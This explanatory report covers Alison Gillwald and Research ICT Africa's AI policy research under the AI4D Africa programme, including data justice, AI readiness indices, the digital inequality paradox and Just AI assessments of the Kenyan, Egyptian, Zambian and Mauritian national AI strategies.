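# Alison Gillwald and Research ICT Africa's AI policy research in the AI4D Africa programme

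## Gillwald, Research ICT Africa and the AI4D Africa programme

Research ICT Africa (RIA) is a digital policy think tank in Cape Town. Its researchers study how African governments regulate telecommunications, the internet, data and, since 2020, artificial intelligence. They also advise some of those governments. Alison Gillwald, a former South African telecommunications regulator, founded RIA and ran it until 2025. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) has provided much of the money for RIA's AI research, mainly through Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D Africa), a programme that IDRC launched with Sweden's aid agency, Sida, in 2020.

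African governments have begun to publish national AI strategies, which set out their goals for AI and the measures they plan to take. A strategy is usually not a law and may come without a budget. RIA's researchers want to know what a country needs before such a plan can do any good, and who would gain if it worked. Gillwald had faced much the same problem with telephones and broadcasting in the 1990s.

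### From regulation to research

Gillwald's career in communications policy began around South Africa's first democratic election in 1994, when she sat on the advisory board of the commission responsible for fair media coverage of the parties, according to Research ICT Africa's biography of her. In 1995 she set up the policy department of the Independent Broadcasting Authority (IBA), the country's first independent broadcasting regulator. President Nelson Mandela then appointed her to the founding council of the South African Telecommunications Regulatory Authority (SATRA). She joined in 1997, according to the University of Cape Town's *Prof Alison Gillwald*.

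Neither regulator had an easy start. Gillwald (2001), in *Experimenting with Institutional Arrangements for Communications Policy and Regulation*, described an IBA that opened in a country with almost no regulatory experience. The government department that had handled licences supplied a licensing officer and a secretary, so the councillors ran the office themselves and later found it hard to stop doing so. SATRA's problems had more to do with its powers. Across fourteen drafts of the telecommunications law, the minister took back much of the authority over licensing. The minister issued the licence for Telkom, the dominant telephone company, and SATRA could only monitor and enforce its terms.

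Gillwald concluded that the industry could "out-regulate" its regulators because they lacked skilled staff, and that they could not defend their decisions because they lacked money. She also inferred that both industry and state covertly wanted these shortages. That inference is harder to accept than the shortages themselves, because they are her main evidence for it and she had sat on one of the councils whose record was in question.

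In *Good intentions, poor outcomes* (2005), Gillwald put more of the blame on market structure. Telkom both owned the network and sold services over it, so it had an ongoing incentive to obstruct competitors who needed that network. Policing such a company takes a lot of work, and the regulator often lacked the legal powers and seldom had the capacity to do it. Gillwald therefore doubted that a developing country could solve the problem by copying international "best practice" or by simply letting more companies in, which would give a struggling regulator even more to supervise. Her doctoral thesis, *Wire Less* (Gillwald, 2012), examined the politics of the same history. She used documents and interviews with decision-makers to try to explain why a fairly well-resourced democracy that understood the value of cheap, widespread communications had failed to provide them. She concluded that the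 state pursued two programmes at once, market reform to win international credibility and state control to transform the sector, and could deliver neither.

By then she had long since left regulation. She founded the LINK Centre at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, which trained regulators and policymakers from southern Africa. Her biography gives the founding year as 1999, while the LINK Centre's *About Us* gives 2000 and traces the centre's roots to a 1996 programme. RIA began as a research network based at the centre. On Think Tanks, a directory of policy institutes, gives RIA's founding year as 2009, which matches its company registration number. But the network was already advising South Africa's Competition Commission in 2003, according to IDRC's *Acacia 2006-2010 Final Report* (2010).

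Acacia was IDRC's earlier programme on information technology in Africa, and RIA was its oldest and largest research grantee. Pare, Ofir and Miller (2010), in *External Review of the IDRC Acacia Program*, put RIA's allocation at $8 million out of a budget of $64.9 million. With this money RIA and its partners surveyed households in 17 countries and found that the gap in access to mobile calls was narrowing while Africa's gap in internet access was widening. Namibia's government also commissioned RIA to compare what mobile networks charged each other for connecting calls, and the regulator used the results to cut those charges by almost half. That account comes from IDRC, which funded RIA. The outside reviewers were less positive about Acacia as a whole, judging its research significant but its strategies for influencing policy of limited effect.

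### Data policy and data justice

RIA's work on data brought it close to AI policy before most African governments had any. In 2021 the African Union Commission asked RIA to help a task team draft a continental data policy, with support from the German development agency GIZ, according to Research ICT Africa's *African Union Data Policy Framework*. Gillwald led the RIA team. The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the framework in early February 2022 (African Union, 2022). The framework does not bind member states, as CIPESA, an African research group on internet policy, notes in *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework Brief*. RIA's next task was an implementation plan with a tool for assessing capacity, which had already been a question in the telephone years.

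In 2021 Gillwald also joined the data governance working group of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international body that grew out of talks among the G7 countries. She and RIA's data team wrote a concept note on "data justice", and the group chose data justice as one of two research themes, according to Research ICT Africa's *RIA joins the global partnership on artificial intelligence* (2021). Gillwald co-led the project with Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University.

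Howson and Gillwald (2022) state the idea most clearly in *A Primer on Data and Social Justice*. They argue that most data law protects individual privacy and treats personal data as the individual's property. But much of the economic value of data appears only when someone with enough computing power combines many people's records, so owning one's own record is worth little. Groups can also be harmed. Data from menstrual-tracking apps, for example, might expose one user and also help a government restrict women's reproductive rights in general. Data justice therefore means fairness in who appears in data, who controls it and who gains or suffers from its use, with privacy as one part of that.

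The primer makes two other points relevant to African AI policy. Influential rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation presuppose democratic government and working institutions, which many developing countries cannot count on. Opening up data is the obvious way to loosen a few companies' hold on it, but Howson and Gillwald accept that open data can expose indigenous communities' knowledge to appropriation. They do not settle how to weigh that risk against the benefit of openness.

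Gillwald's name is prominent in this work, but others also contributed. The primer draws heavily on earlier guides by the Alan Turing Institute in London, and Research ICT Africa's *Putting data justice into practice* (2022) credits Kelle Howson, then a senior research associate there, as lead author.

In January 2025, Research ICT Africa named Pria Chetty, a specialist in technology law and regulation, to succeed Gillwald as executive director (Research ICT Africa, 2025). Chetty took over on 1 July 2025 after a six-month handover, and Gillwald gave up all executive functions (Research ICT Africa, *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July*, 2025). Gillwald stayed on as Distinguished Fellow, and Tech Policy Press' *Alison Gillwald* gives her current title as Emeritus Distinguished Fellow. She is also an adjunct professor at the University of Cape Town, where she runs a doctoral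 programme on digital and data governance, and she advised South Africa's government during its G20 presidency in 2025.

### AI4D Africa

IDRC published a white paper on AI and human development in 2018, and two years later it began building a programme based on it with Sida. In September 2020 the two agencies offered CAD 2.5 million for two African policy research centres, one English-speaking and one French-speaking, through AI4D's *Call for Proposals for Policy Research Centres* (2020). AI4D introduced the full CAD 20 million programme at a webinar on 7 December 2020.

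Policy research was one strand of the AI4D Africa programme, alongside training and support for new applications of AI. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* describes the strand's first year, with grants of between CAD 300,000 and CAD 1.2 million. RIA became the policy think tank for southern Africa. A centre at Strathmore University in Kenya took the same role for eastern Africa, and Niyel, an organisation in Senegal, set out to build a network of French-speaking researchers. The African Union's development agency worked on a model AI policy for governments to adapt. RIA also ran the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which was to study the effects of AI in Africa and give African researchers a stronger voice in global debates.

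IDRC's early article on the policy partners describes this first phase as a four-year partnership, while its later overview, *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, gives five years, from 2020 to 2025. Both put the funding at CAD 20 million. An extension would explain the different lengths.

The British government joined for the second phase. IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* announced the partnership around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The partnership was worth nearly CAD 70 million, including CAD 11.2 million from IDRC, and formed part of a CAD 130 million effort by a wider group of funders. AI4D's *About* dates the start of this phase to 2024 and reports a further CAD 35 million, announced that year, to extend the programme into Asia and the Pacific. Together the two amounts come to a little over CAD 100 million,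 which matches the total IDRC now gives. Only a small part of this funding concerns RIA, whose main listed grant equals about 6 per cent of the original CAD 20 million.

### Two projects and the people behind them

RIA's first AI project, "AI in Africa Policy", ran from January 2020 to June 2021 with IDRC's support. RIA files it under the AI4D name, although it began eleven months before AI4D Africa launched. Research ICT Africa's *AI in Africa Policy (AI4D)* describes a plan to map where Africans were already encountering AI, for instance in digital identity schemes, video surveillance and automated decisions by public bodies, and then to examine the interests of states, companies and citizens in each. Gillwald co-wrote the project's brief. The next section covers the AI readiness studies that came out of this period.

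The second project, Africa Just AI, overlapped with the first by a few months. Research ICT Africa's *Africa Just AI* lists its dates as February 2021 to January 2026. Its work included assessments of national AI strategies and two international conferences, in 2024 and 2026. AI4D's *Just AI Center* lists the matching grant as CAD 1,247,800, with Rachel Adams as principal investigator. The purpose was to give policymakers timely research on how AI could contribute to sustainable economies, what rules would help governments detect and reduce its risks, and what data governance it would require. AI4D ties this grant to a four-year partnership, but the project lasted five years, so RIA may have spent more on it than the listed sum.

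Adams also led the African Observatory on Responsible AI while it belonged to RIA. In early 2024 Adams and Fola Adeleke founded a separate organisation in South Africa, the Global Center on AI Governance, and the observatory is now one of its two main projects, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. The other is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries and which IDRC's *Combating inequality with responsible artificial intelligence* earlier described as a collaboration with RIA. The observatory's studies from before it moved are therefore RIA's work, and later ones are the new centre's.

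Chetty and Araba Sey wrote the Just AI Framework of Inquiry (2025), the set of questions that RIA uses to judge national strategies. Sey was RIA's deputy director until she stepped down, and Research ICT Africa's *Naila Govan-Vassen promoted to Deputy Director* announced her successor. Gillwald directed the organisation for most of the five years and reviewed some of the later work. Her colleagues took up many of her themes, above all data justice and the weakness of institutions, but they reached their own conclusions, so an RIA report does not necessarily express her views.

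### Strategy, readiness and capacity

AI readiness, a term that recurs throughout this research, is how far a country has the laws, institutions, skills, data and infrastructure to use and govern AI. There is no agreed way to measure it. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a Readiness Assessment Methodology that governments use to find gaps in their own laws, skills and institutions for the ethical development of AI. Other measures give more weight to investment and innovation, so a country can look ready by one measure but not by another.

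Implementation capacity is narrower than readiness. It is the money, staff, legal powers and coordination a state needs to carry out its strategy. A country with fast networks and plenty of programmers could score well on readiness even if the ministry in charge of its AI strategy had two officials and no budget.

Suppose a government commits in its strategy to creating an AI regulator, and a bank's credit-scoring software then starts rejecting applicants from poor districts. Before the regulator can act, parliament has to pass a law that creates it and lets it demand the bank's records and order changes. The finance ministry has to fund it, and someone has to appoint its head and hire people who can test a scoring model, even though banks pay better. The regulator also has to agree with the central bank and the data protection authority on who handles the complaint, or each may leave it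 to the others.

Rwanda went a step beyond such a promise in June 2026, when it approved a national AI agency, the first dedicated AI institution in an African country (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). The approval does not settle what resources the agency will have. SATRA had a founding law and a full council in the late 1990s, but by Gillwald's account it still could not keep up with the companies it regulated.

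## What African countries need before AI can benefit them

### Readiness on African terms

Sey, Govan-Vassen, Gillwald and Alex Comninos wrote *AI in Africa Policy Project* as the brief for RIA's first AI project. It asked how ready Africa was to adopt beneficial AI and what readiness would mean there. It observed that multinational companies, corporate foundations and commercial analysts were leading the debate on AI ethics and had an interest in letting the industry regulate itself. International organisations, researchers and activists in richer countries took a more public-spirited approach, but the brief argued that neither rich countries nor companies should set the norms alone. Readiness could take a different form where power was distributed differently, so researchers needed to study it in Africa.

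Their evidence was mostly about law. More than half of African countries had no data protection law, and only five had ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. The ratification count was already old, since the brief cites an index from 2020 and the African Union (2024) dates the fifth ratification to May 2019 and the eighth to February 2020.

Most African countries have since passed data protection laws. By April 2026, 44 had such laws and 37 had working authorities, according to CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a survey by a research centre at Strathmore University. At least seven countries therefore have a law but no working authority to enforce it. The Malabo Convention came into force in 2023, but only 16 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified it by late 2025. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries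 adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) attributes this to the convention combining electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity, while African governments have generally legislated on data protection and cybersecurity separately. Youth Democracy Cohort (2026), an advocacy group, however, counts 20 ratifications.

The brief wrongly named Kenya and Tunisia as the only African countries with an AI strategy. Mauritius had published one in 2018, and the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) dates Tunisia's to 2022 and Kenya's to 2025. Sey and her co-authors had taken the claim from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that ranks governments by AI readiness.

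### The digital inequality paradox

Gillwald has long argued that better laws and more connections will not be enough. In its submission to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation, Research ICT Africa described what it calls the digital inequality paradox, in which digital inequality grows as more people come online. Gillwald, the first of the submission's fifteen named authors, had published the paper *From Digital Divide to Digital Inequality* in 2017.

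Each new basic phone subscriber narrows the gap between people who can call and text and those who cannot. What a person gets from the internet also depends on their device, their skills, the languages they read, and the price and speed of data. Someone who buys a small data bundle on Fridays to check messages counts as connected, and so does an accountant with fibre at home. When AI tools arrive that need a steady connection and fluent English, the accountant can start using them that day, so the gap between the two grows even though the Friday user has lost nothing.

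A second problem is that AI learns from data people leave behind, and those who are offline or barely online leave little. Systems trained on everyone else's data may serve them badly or discriminate against them. RIA's researchers accept that more careful design can reduce some of this bias, but they doubt it can correct for the inequality in who produces the data.

RIA's main evidence comes from After Access, a household survey whose predecessors go back to 2004. For the 2022–2023 round, researchers sampled at least 1,000 households in each of seven countries and interviewed one randomly chosen person per household. *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), which RIA presented at the African School on Internet Governance, reports that only 38 per cent of people were online. Among those who were, 97 per cent used social networks, but fewer than 20 per cent worked online and fewer than 30 per cent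 used government services. Very small businesses had a similar gap between access and use. In South Africa, 65 per cent had a smartphone for the business but 38 per cent used the internet for it; in Ethiopia, the figures were 26 and 5 per cent.

South Africa still has work to do on connectivity before it moves on to AI. Its rate of internet use is about 70 per cent, far above the other countries in the survey, and men's access exceeds women's by only 2 per cent. But women who are online use the internet less than men for work and public services, and in *Digital Africa post the Pandemic* RIA concluded that the high average masks deep inequality among people whose disadvantages overlap, such as poor women in rural areas.

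The national average for internet access can rise while the gap between towns and villages widens. Suppose half of a country's people live in towns, where 60 per cent are online, and half in villages, where 16 per cent are. The national figure is 38 per cent. If access grows to 80 per cent in towns and 20 per cent in villages, the national figure rises to 50 per cent, but the gap widens from 44 to 60 percentage points.

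RIA's own trend figures complicate the paradox. South African men were 36 per cent more likely than women to be online in 2012, but only 2 per cent more likely in 2022. Over the same decade, Ghana's gap fell from 91 to 27 per cent and Kenya's from 60 to 23. Nigeria's hardly changed, and Uganda's fell sharply by 2018 and then rose again. Gaps in access seem to close in the better-connected countries, so the paradox has to depend on differences in what people can do once they are online. RIA presented usage figures only for 2022, which are good evidence that this gap is wide but weak evidence that it is widening.

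More recent interviews help explain why people may gain little from a connection. ITU's *Beyond the Access Gap* reports that RIA spoke to over 1,000 people in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda, and described women who ration data because of its cost or whose husbands control the phone. Telephone companies could not have supplied this information. Partridge's *Internet usage trends in South Africa* (2022) points out that where most people prepay, researchers need household surveys to break the figures down by sex, income, education and location.

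### AI programmes already under way

As planned, RIA's first AI project also looked at AI already in use. *Mapping policy and capacity for artificial intelligence for development in Africa* (Sey, Razzano and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project covered digital identity, video surveillance, and skills and work, with a further study of financial technology and gender. The researchers first searched for examples across the continent, then picked a few to examine closely.

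In their research on skills and work, *Case Studies on AI Skills Capacity-building and AI in Workforce Development* (2021), Sey and Mudongo found 31 training programmes in seven countries. One of their case studies was the Africa AI Accelerator in Ghana, which gave start-ups six months of free training and mentoring and introduced them to investors. Ghana Tech Lab ran it, IBM supplied the technical courses and GIZ was a partner. The lab's core funding came from e-Transform, a USD 97 million World Bank project whose aims included improving Ghana's public services.

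The accelerator's first intake, in August 2020, had eleven start-ups from Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and South Africa. One had an app for diagnosing skin diseases and another a monitoring system for fish farmers. Sey and Mudongo asked who was likely to gain. Applicants needed a for-profit business at least a year old and enough free time to attend every session, which favoured well-educated people in cities. Fifteen of the 22 founders were men. The ideal customers had smartphones, which only about 35 per cent of Ghanaians owned. None of the products was directly useful for public services, despite the purpose of the World Bank project.

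Sey and Mudongo thought universities might do more good in the long run, since they train more people each year and teach a wider range of skills, including how to govern AI. They concluded that AI for development might sometimes have to mean "slow AI".

Sey and Mudongo report little about results in this case because the first group had only just finished. They worked mostly from websites and a few interviews, and could not reach public officials. They acknowledge that private programmes are easier to find this way than government ones because they advertise themselves. They had better evidence on who could get into the accelerator, since the entry rules and the founders' names were public.

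Their other case was Harambee, a South African organisation that matches young people with jobs. It was testing machine learning to predict which candidates would do well, partly from where they lived. Apartheid planners had deliberately put marginalised communities far from work and schools, so a model that learns from addresses can repeat the exclusion even if race is not in its data. Harambee left the decisions to people and added other measures, such as tests of learning ability.

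### Economic policy and scarce capacity

RIA proposed economic policies in AI4D's *Navigating the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Economic Development in Africa* (April 2024), which Sandra Makumbirofa, Andrew Rens, Andrew Partridge and Roland Banya wrote and Gillwald helped to review and edit. The four writers read the academic literature and interviewed regulators, academics, company staff and members of AI associations. They don't give the number of interviews or quote from them, so it is hard to tell which proposals came from African experience and which from the literature.

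Their boldest proposal is strict liability. If diagnostic software missed a tumour and the patient came to harm, the company providing it would have to pay even if nobody had been careless, and it could not use a contract to avoid liability. The reasoning is that companies decide what AI to build and where to use it, so they are best placed to prevent harm and should have the strongest incentive to do so.

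Strict liability requires relatively little from the state beyond working courts, because the injured person brings the case. That person still needs a lawyer and a way to prove that the software caused the harm. African countries also import most of their AI, as Makumbirofa and colleagues note, so a successful claimant may find that the company has no assets in the country.

Competition policy requires far more. AI markets favour early entrants because the first system is expensive to build, each extra customer costs little, and customers find it hard to switch. Pricing software can also keep prices high without any managers agreeing to do so, which makes collusion difficult to prove. Makumbirofa and colleagues want African competition authorities to work together across borders, with the African Union encouraging common rules. But they acknowledge that these authorities may lack the expertise,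 money and specialised tools to investigate an algorithm. Cooperation would let small countries share experts, but only if some of the authorities have them.

African governments collect about 15 per cent of GDP in taxes, partly because so much of the economy is informal. AI could help revenue offices find taxpayers and check returns, so the authors recommend newer systems, better training and common data formats. But these offices are short of usable data and of people who can run AI systems, and governments would need money to hire those people before AI could help them raise more. A grant could cover the first year or two, but the government would then have to pay the salaries.

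Under the proposal on jobs, the International Labour Organization would publish a yearly list of jobs broken down into tasks, marking whether AI complements each task, replaces it or makes no difference. Governments would then regularly audit skills against that list. For example, the list might mark a bank teller's cash counting as replaceable and advising a worried customer as work that AI could support. Ministries could use the results to decide whom to retrain and in what. The audits would depend on reaching informal workers, whom no employer registers, and on nationally representative data, which the paper calls sparse in Africa.

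They suggest paying for such data with a share of the fees for registering internet domain names. Even 1 per cent would go a long way, they write, and the countries with the most internet use would pay the most per head. They don't estimate the revenue, and how much it could fund depends heavily on who would share it. A country with 100,000 domain names at USD 10 each would raise USD 10,000 a year from a 1 per cent levy, or USD 10 for each household in a survey the size of After Access. A levy pooled across the world would raise much more, but an organisation would have to collect and distribute it. RIA runs such surveys, so it stands to benefit from the plan.

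### What readiness rankings miss

Governments often use rankings to see where they stand on AI. Sey and Mudongo already doubted these rankings in 2021, because Oxford Insights judged a country's human capital for AI by proxies such as its number of science and engineering graduates.

Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*, examined the 2022 edition of the same index more closely. The index covered 52 of the African Union's 55 members, but its open-data scores came from a source that covered only 23 of them, and it gave countries without data a zero. A government with a decent collection of public data could therefore get the same score as one with none. The index relied on a world university ranking to measure engineering education, and the only African universities in that ranking were from South Africa and Egypt.

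Diallo and colleagues then compared the scores of four countries with their laws and policies. Kenya came 90th and scored poorly on government, although it had set up an AI taskforce in 2018 and later adopted a ten-year digital plan. Egypt came 65th, with low marks for technology despite publishing more AI research than any other African country and making it easier to start a technology company. Mauritius came 57th, the highest in Africa, but its decent data score was too generous, because its data protection law had unclear powers of enforcement. Angola came 163rd, which Diallo and colleagues thought was about right.

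The zeros are their strongest evidence, because they lower a country's score for reasons unrelated to the country. The Kenyan example is less convincing. A taskforce and a plan show what a government intends to do, and a ranking that gave more credit for them would be an even worse measure of whether the government can do it.

Oxford Insights has since redesigned the index. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) measure how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, whereas earlier editions measured how ready it was to use AI in public services. They score 195 countries on 69 indicators. Sub-Saharan Africa comes last of nine regions, with an average of 29.12. South Africa is 65th, Mauritius 67th, Kenya 68th and Nigeria 70th. Kenya's apparent rise since 2022 is weak evidence of improvement because the method has changed so much.

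The new index scores policy capacity separately, which roughly means having a clear AI policy backed by some resources and international cooperation. Nigeria ranks 35th on policy capacity and 70th overall. Egypt, which the index places in another region, scored 100 out of 100 on policy capacity but 57.5 overall, according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. (The Egyptian figures probably come from the first version of the index, which Oxford Insights corrected in January 2026.) South Africa leads its region without a finished AI strategy. Iida and colleagues find that sub-Saharan Africa's most important gaps are in AI infrastructure and in governments' own use of AI, and publishing a strategy does not close either gap.

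### Who decides what Africa should be ready for

Some critics object to the idea that African countries should prepare for AI at all. Bobina Zulfa argued this in *Another false dawn for Africa?* (2025), an article promoted by APC, an international network of internet activists. Zulfa observed that governments, donors, civil society groups and engineers had all come to accept that AI would somehow develop the continent, although unequal power had shaped Africa's part in AI so far. Zulfa calls this story "AI for Development", or AI4D, which is also the name of the programme that funds RIA.

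The Stimson Center's *Needs and Wants* objects that governments, companies or donors in richer countries often define the problems that AI should solve. A donor can have this influence without changing anyone's findings. If there is money to study responsible AI and none to study village electricity, researchers will tend to write papers on responsible AI, and ministers will read them. Okolo (2025), one of Diallo's co-authors, warns in *AI is not Africa's savior* that excitement about AI should not distract governments from their other development needs.

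IDRC replies that Africans lead the work. In *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading talent development*, it points to a laboratory in Ghana led by Jerry Kponyo of the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, and to scholarships run from Kenya by the African Centre for Technology Studies. In its submission to the Global Digital Compact, RIA described its research as independent and said the views there were not those of its donors.

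RIA's record partly supports this. With IDRC funding, Sey and Mudongo criticised an accelerator that the World Bank and GIZ had supported, and GIZ has also funded RIA. But local leadership does more to address the worry about biased findings than the worry about who picks the subject. Even After Access, which is more about basic connectivity than AI, depends on foreign money. The Gates Foundation paid for the 2022 round, according to Research ICT Africa's *After Access 2022 survey*, and Sida and IDRC had supported earlier ones. The 2022 round covered seven countries, compared with 17 in the Acacia years. A levy on domain names would make the survey less dependent on donors, if governments agreed to collect it.

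## Four national AI strategies assessed: Kenya, Egypt, Zambia and Mauritius

The OECD's overview lists 17 African countries that had adopted a national AI strategy by April 2026. Its table has 18 entries because Zimbabwe appears twice, for 2023 and 2026. Lesotho is also listed as still developing its strategy, so 16 may be the safer count. Either way, fewer than a third of the African Union's members have a strategy.

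RIA's researchers assessed four of these strategies in late 2025. According to RIA's list of publications, the analysis of Kenya's strategy came out on 29 October, Egypt's on 31 October, and Zambia's and Mauritius's on 19 November. The researchers based all four on the Just AI Framework of Inquiry, which Chetty and Sey had published on 10 October.

### Justice instead of fairness

RIA had already argued in its first AI project that companies and rich countries should not set the norms for AI on their own. According to Gentech News' *Research ICT Africa Develops Just AI Framework for Africa*, RIA now thinks the usual principles of AI governance, such as ethics, fairness and responsibility, are inadequate for Africa, partly because they suit countries with very different politics and infrastructure. Chetty adds that justice requires redress for past harms as well as better systems in future.

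Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* (2026) distinguishes fairness from justice by the questions people ask about a system. To check for fairness, they ask whether it treats similar cases alike or how much measurable bias it has. To check for justice, they also ask who built it, who owns the infrastructure, who controls the data, who captures the value and who misses out.

The two checks can give different results for credit scoring. Lenders train credit-scoring systems on past loans, and Research ICT Africa's *What does Just AI look like in practice?* (2026) points out that formal lenders shut out many people for decades, especially rural women. A developer could adjust the model until it approves men and women with equal repayment records at the same rate, and it would pass a common fairness test. But a woman who has never had a loan has no repayment record, so she might still not get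 one.

The broader questions are harder to answer consistently. Two analysts who apply the same fairness measure to the same data should get the same number, but they could easily disagree about who captures the value of a system or how much of that value a community ought to keep.

Chetty and Sey's *RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry* sets out nine connected inquiries, including structural inequality, human rights, democratic governance, economic justice, data justice and sustainability. To apply an inquiry, analysts have to turn it into questions about a strategy's text. Under democratic governance, they might ask who will oversee AI and whom the government consulted. In *Decoding Zambia's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, Nyakundi and Chetty (2025) count Zambia's proposal for a council with clear duties as a strength, but find a gap in that marginalised people had no real part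 in drafting the strategy.

The results warrant some caution, partly because Chetty co-wrote the Framework and all four analyses, the first of which appeared only 19 days after it. Research ICT Africa's *Africa Just AI Lab*, which describes the project behind the analyses, also starts from the view that current AI governance is inadequate and that AI systems take value from Africa without giving comparable benefits in return. Analysts who start from that view will probably find gaps in almost any strategy. RIA is still refining the Framework, and in July 2026 it published eighteen conference papers by researchers who had applied the Framework to subjects such as biometrics and health data, according to Research ICT Africa's *New conference proceedings*. These researchers are a wider group of users, although they were presenting at RIA's own conference.

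### The four analyses

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*, dated March 2025, aims to make the country Africa's leading centre for developing AI models. Akello and Chetty, in *Decoding Kenya's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, credit it for its human rights protections and environmental commitments. They want it to do more to distribute AI's benefits fairly, recognise collective data rights, and strengthen democratic oversight and ecological accountability. The strategy's foreword does promise to share the benefits equitably, so the disagreement is probably about how the government would do this.

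Collective data rights are the least familiar item on that list. For example, a company might pay speakers of a minority language in Kenya small sums to record sentences, then own the resulting model of their language. Each speaker would have agreed, but the community would have no say in what happens to the model. At RIA's conference in March 2026, Melissa Omino and three colleagues discussed a proposed framework for a Kenyan language collection that would treat language communities as rights holders and give them a share of the benefits. They left open how to protect such a collection from changes of government and private capture over decades.

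The Kenyan government thanks IDRC and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office for supporting its strategy. These donors also fund AI4D Africa, so they backed both the strategy and the research that criticised it.

Egypt updated its strategy in 2025. In *Decoding Egypt's National AI Strategy through a Just AI Lens*, Moyo and Chetty praise the strategy's attention to digital infrastructure, workforce development and ethical regulation. They think it should pay more attention to human rights safeguards, democratic participation and inclusive data governance. These gaps mostly concern what citizens could do about the way their government builds and uses AI.

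Zambia's strategy, launched in November 2024, covers health care, agriculture, education, mining, climate and public services. Nyakundi and Chetty assessed it on structural inequality, human rights, sustainability and democratic governance. They thought the proposed National AI Council and the technical groups for each sector gave Zambia a reasonable basis for accountable coordination. The government had consulted many organisations, but Nyakundi and Chetty found that marginalised people had little meaningful part in the process. They also wanted a broader idea of sustainability that connected environmental goals to job losses and to how farming and mining communities share in the gains.

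Hadebe and Chetty (2025), in *Decoding Mauritius' National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, were the most critical. They accept that the country's digital ambitions are realistic, given its high internet use and advanced technology sector, and that the strategy fits its wider development plans. But they want Mauritius to add six principles: human rights, democratic governance, economic justice, equity and inclusion, data justice, and sustainability. This would mean enforcing human rights impact assessments, building gender equity and disability support into training, and measuring AI's environmental footprint in a standard way.

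Hadebe and Chetty judged the 2018 Mauritian strategy against a standard that RIA wrote seven years later, which makes the long list of omissions less surprising. The list may still be useful, because Mauritius planned to update the strategy in 2026, according to the OECD.

### Gaps in content and gaps in delivery

All four analyses are mainly about what a strategy leaves out. A careful reader can identify these omissions from the document, but a government may have addressed the subject elsewhere. The OECD reports that Mauritius has a data strategy and a data management office, for example, so an omission from its AI strategy does not prove that the country has no policy on the subject.

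A strategy can also be complete on paper and fail because the government does not carry it out. Researchers need to check budgets, appointments and enforcement records to find out whether this has happened. A feature that looks good in the text can also cause trouble later. Nyakundi and Chetty saw Zambia's division of duties among several institutions as a strength, but Kimumwe, writing for CIPESA, sees a risk in similar arrangements in Rwanda and Ethiopia, because agencies may have different priorities or fight over power.

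Under Rwanda's policy, an office in the technology ministry is responsible for implementation, the utilities regulator develops ethical guidelines and the cybersecurity authority oversees data protection. The AI agency that Rwanda approved in June 2026 might take over some of this work.

### Kenya's KSh 152 billion

Kenya is the best case for comparing a strategy with a budget because it has published the strategy's cost. The government needs at least KSh 152 billion to carry out the strategy by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* converts this to about USD 1.18 billion and notes that the government has not fully resolved how to finance it.

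The cost is KSh 30.4 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. Kimumwe found no dedicated allocation for the strategy in Kenya's 2026/27 budget. The whole ICT sector received KSh 8.6 billion, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online. That is about 28 per cent of the strategy's annual cost. The infrastructure half alone would need KSh 15.2 billion a year.

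Despite these figures, Kenya may still be funding its AI goals through spending on broadband and digital skills, which the strategy needs. The costs may also not fall evenly across the five years. It is unclear how much of the KSh 152 billion the treasury was supposed to pay. Citizen Digital makes it sound like a government expense, but the strategy counts on public and private investment and invites international partners to help.

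Even if companies and donors paid three-quarters of the cost, the government's share would be KSh 7.6 billion a year, or nearly 90 per cent of the current ICT allocation. The plans are also very ambitious. They include factories for assembling devices and a national semiconductor plant within five years, according to CIPIT's *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*.

Kenya's record on laws and institutions is mixed. At the launch, the minister, William Kabogo, promised to send an AI bill to parliament within four months. A year later, speakers at RIA's conference were discussing a draft. Loise Ochanda asked who would control the regulatory system and in whose interest. Angella Ndaka feared that the bill would overregulate small African start-ups while global companies continued to face little accountability.

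On 30 June 2026, fifteen months after the date on the strategy, the government announced a committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Govt Unveils AI Committee to Steer National Strategy* (2026). This is some progress, but Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy* describes the country as still working towards a national AI policy, which the strategy lists as an early milestone. Kihaki's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* reports that AI has no dedicated funding, and connects this to doubts about whether Kenya is ready to regulate the technology before the 2027 elections.

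Most of this happened after Akello and Chetty wrote, and they could not have learned it from the strategy. Money would not fix what they criticised either, because Kenya could raise the full KSh 152 billion and build everything in the plan without giving language communities any rights over their data.

### Delivery in other countries

Kimumwe notes that few African governments estimate what their AI strategies will cost. This makes Kenya's shortfall easier to see than most, though countries without estimates could be doing worse. Rwanda has a funding framework for individual projects, while Egypt and Mauritius rely on the budgets of existing programmes. At RIA's conference, Sally Ncube warned that a clause making measures "subject to availability of funding" often hinders optimistic strategies.

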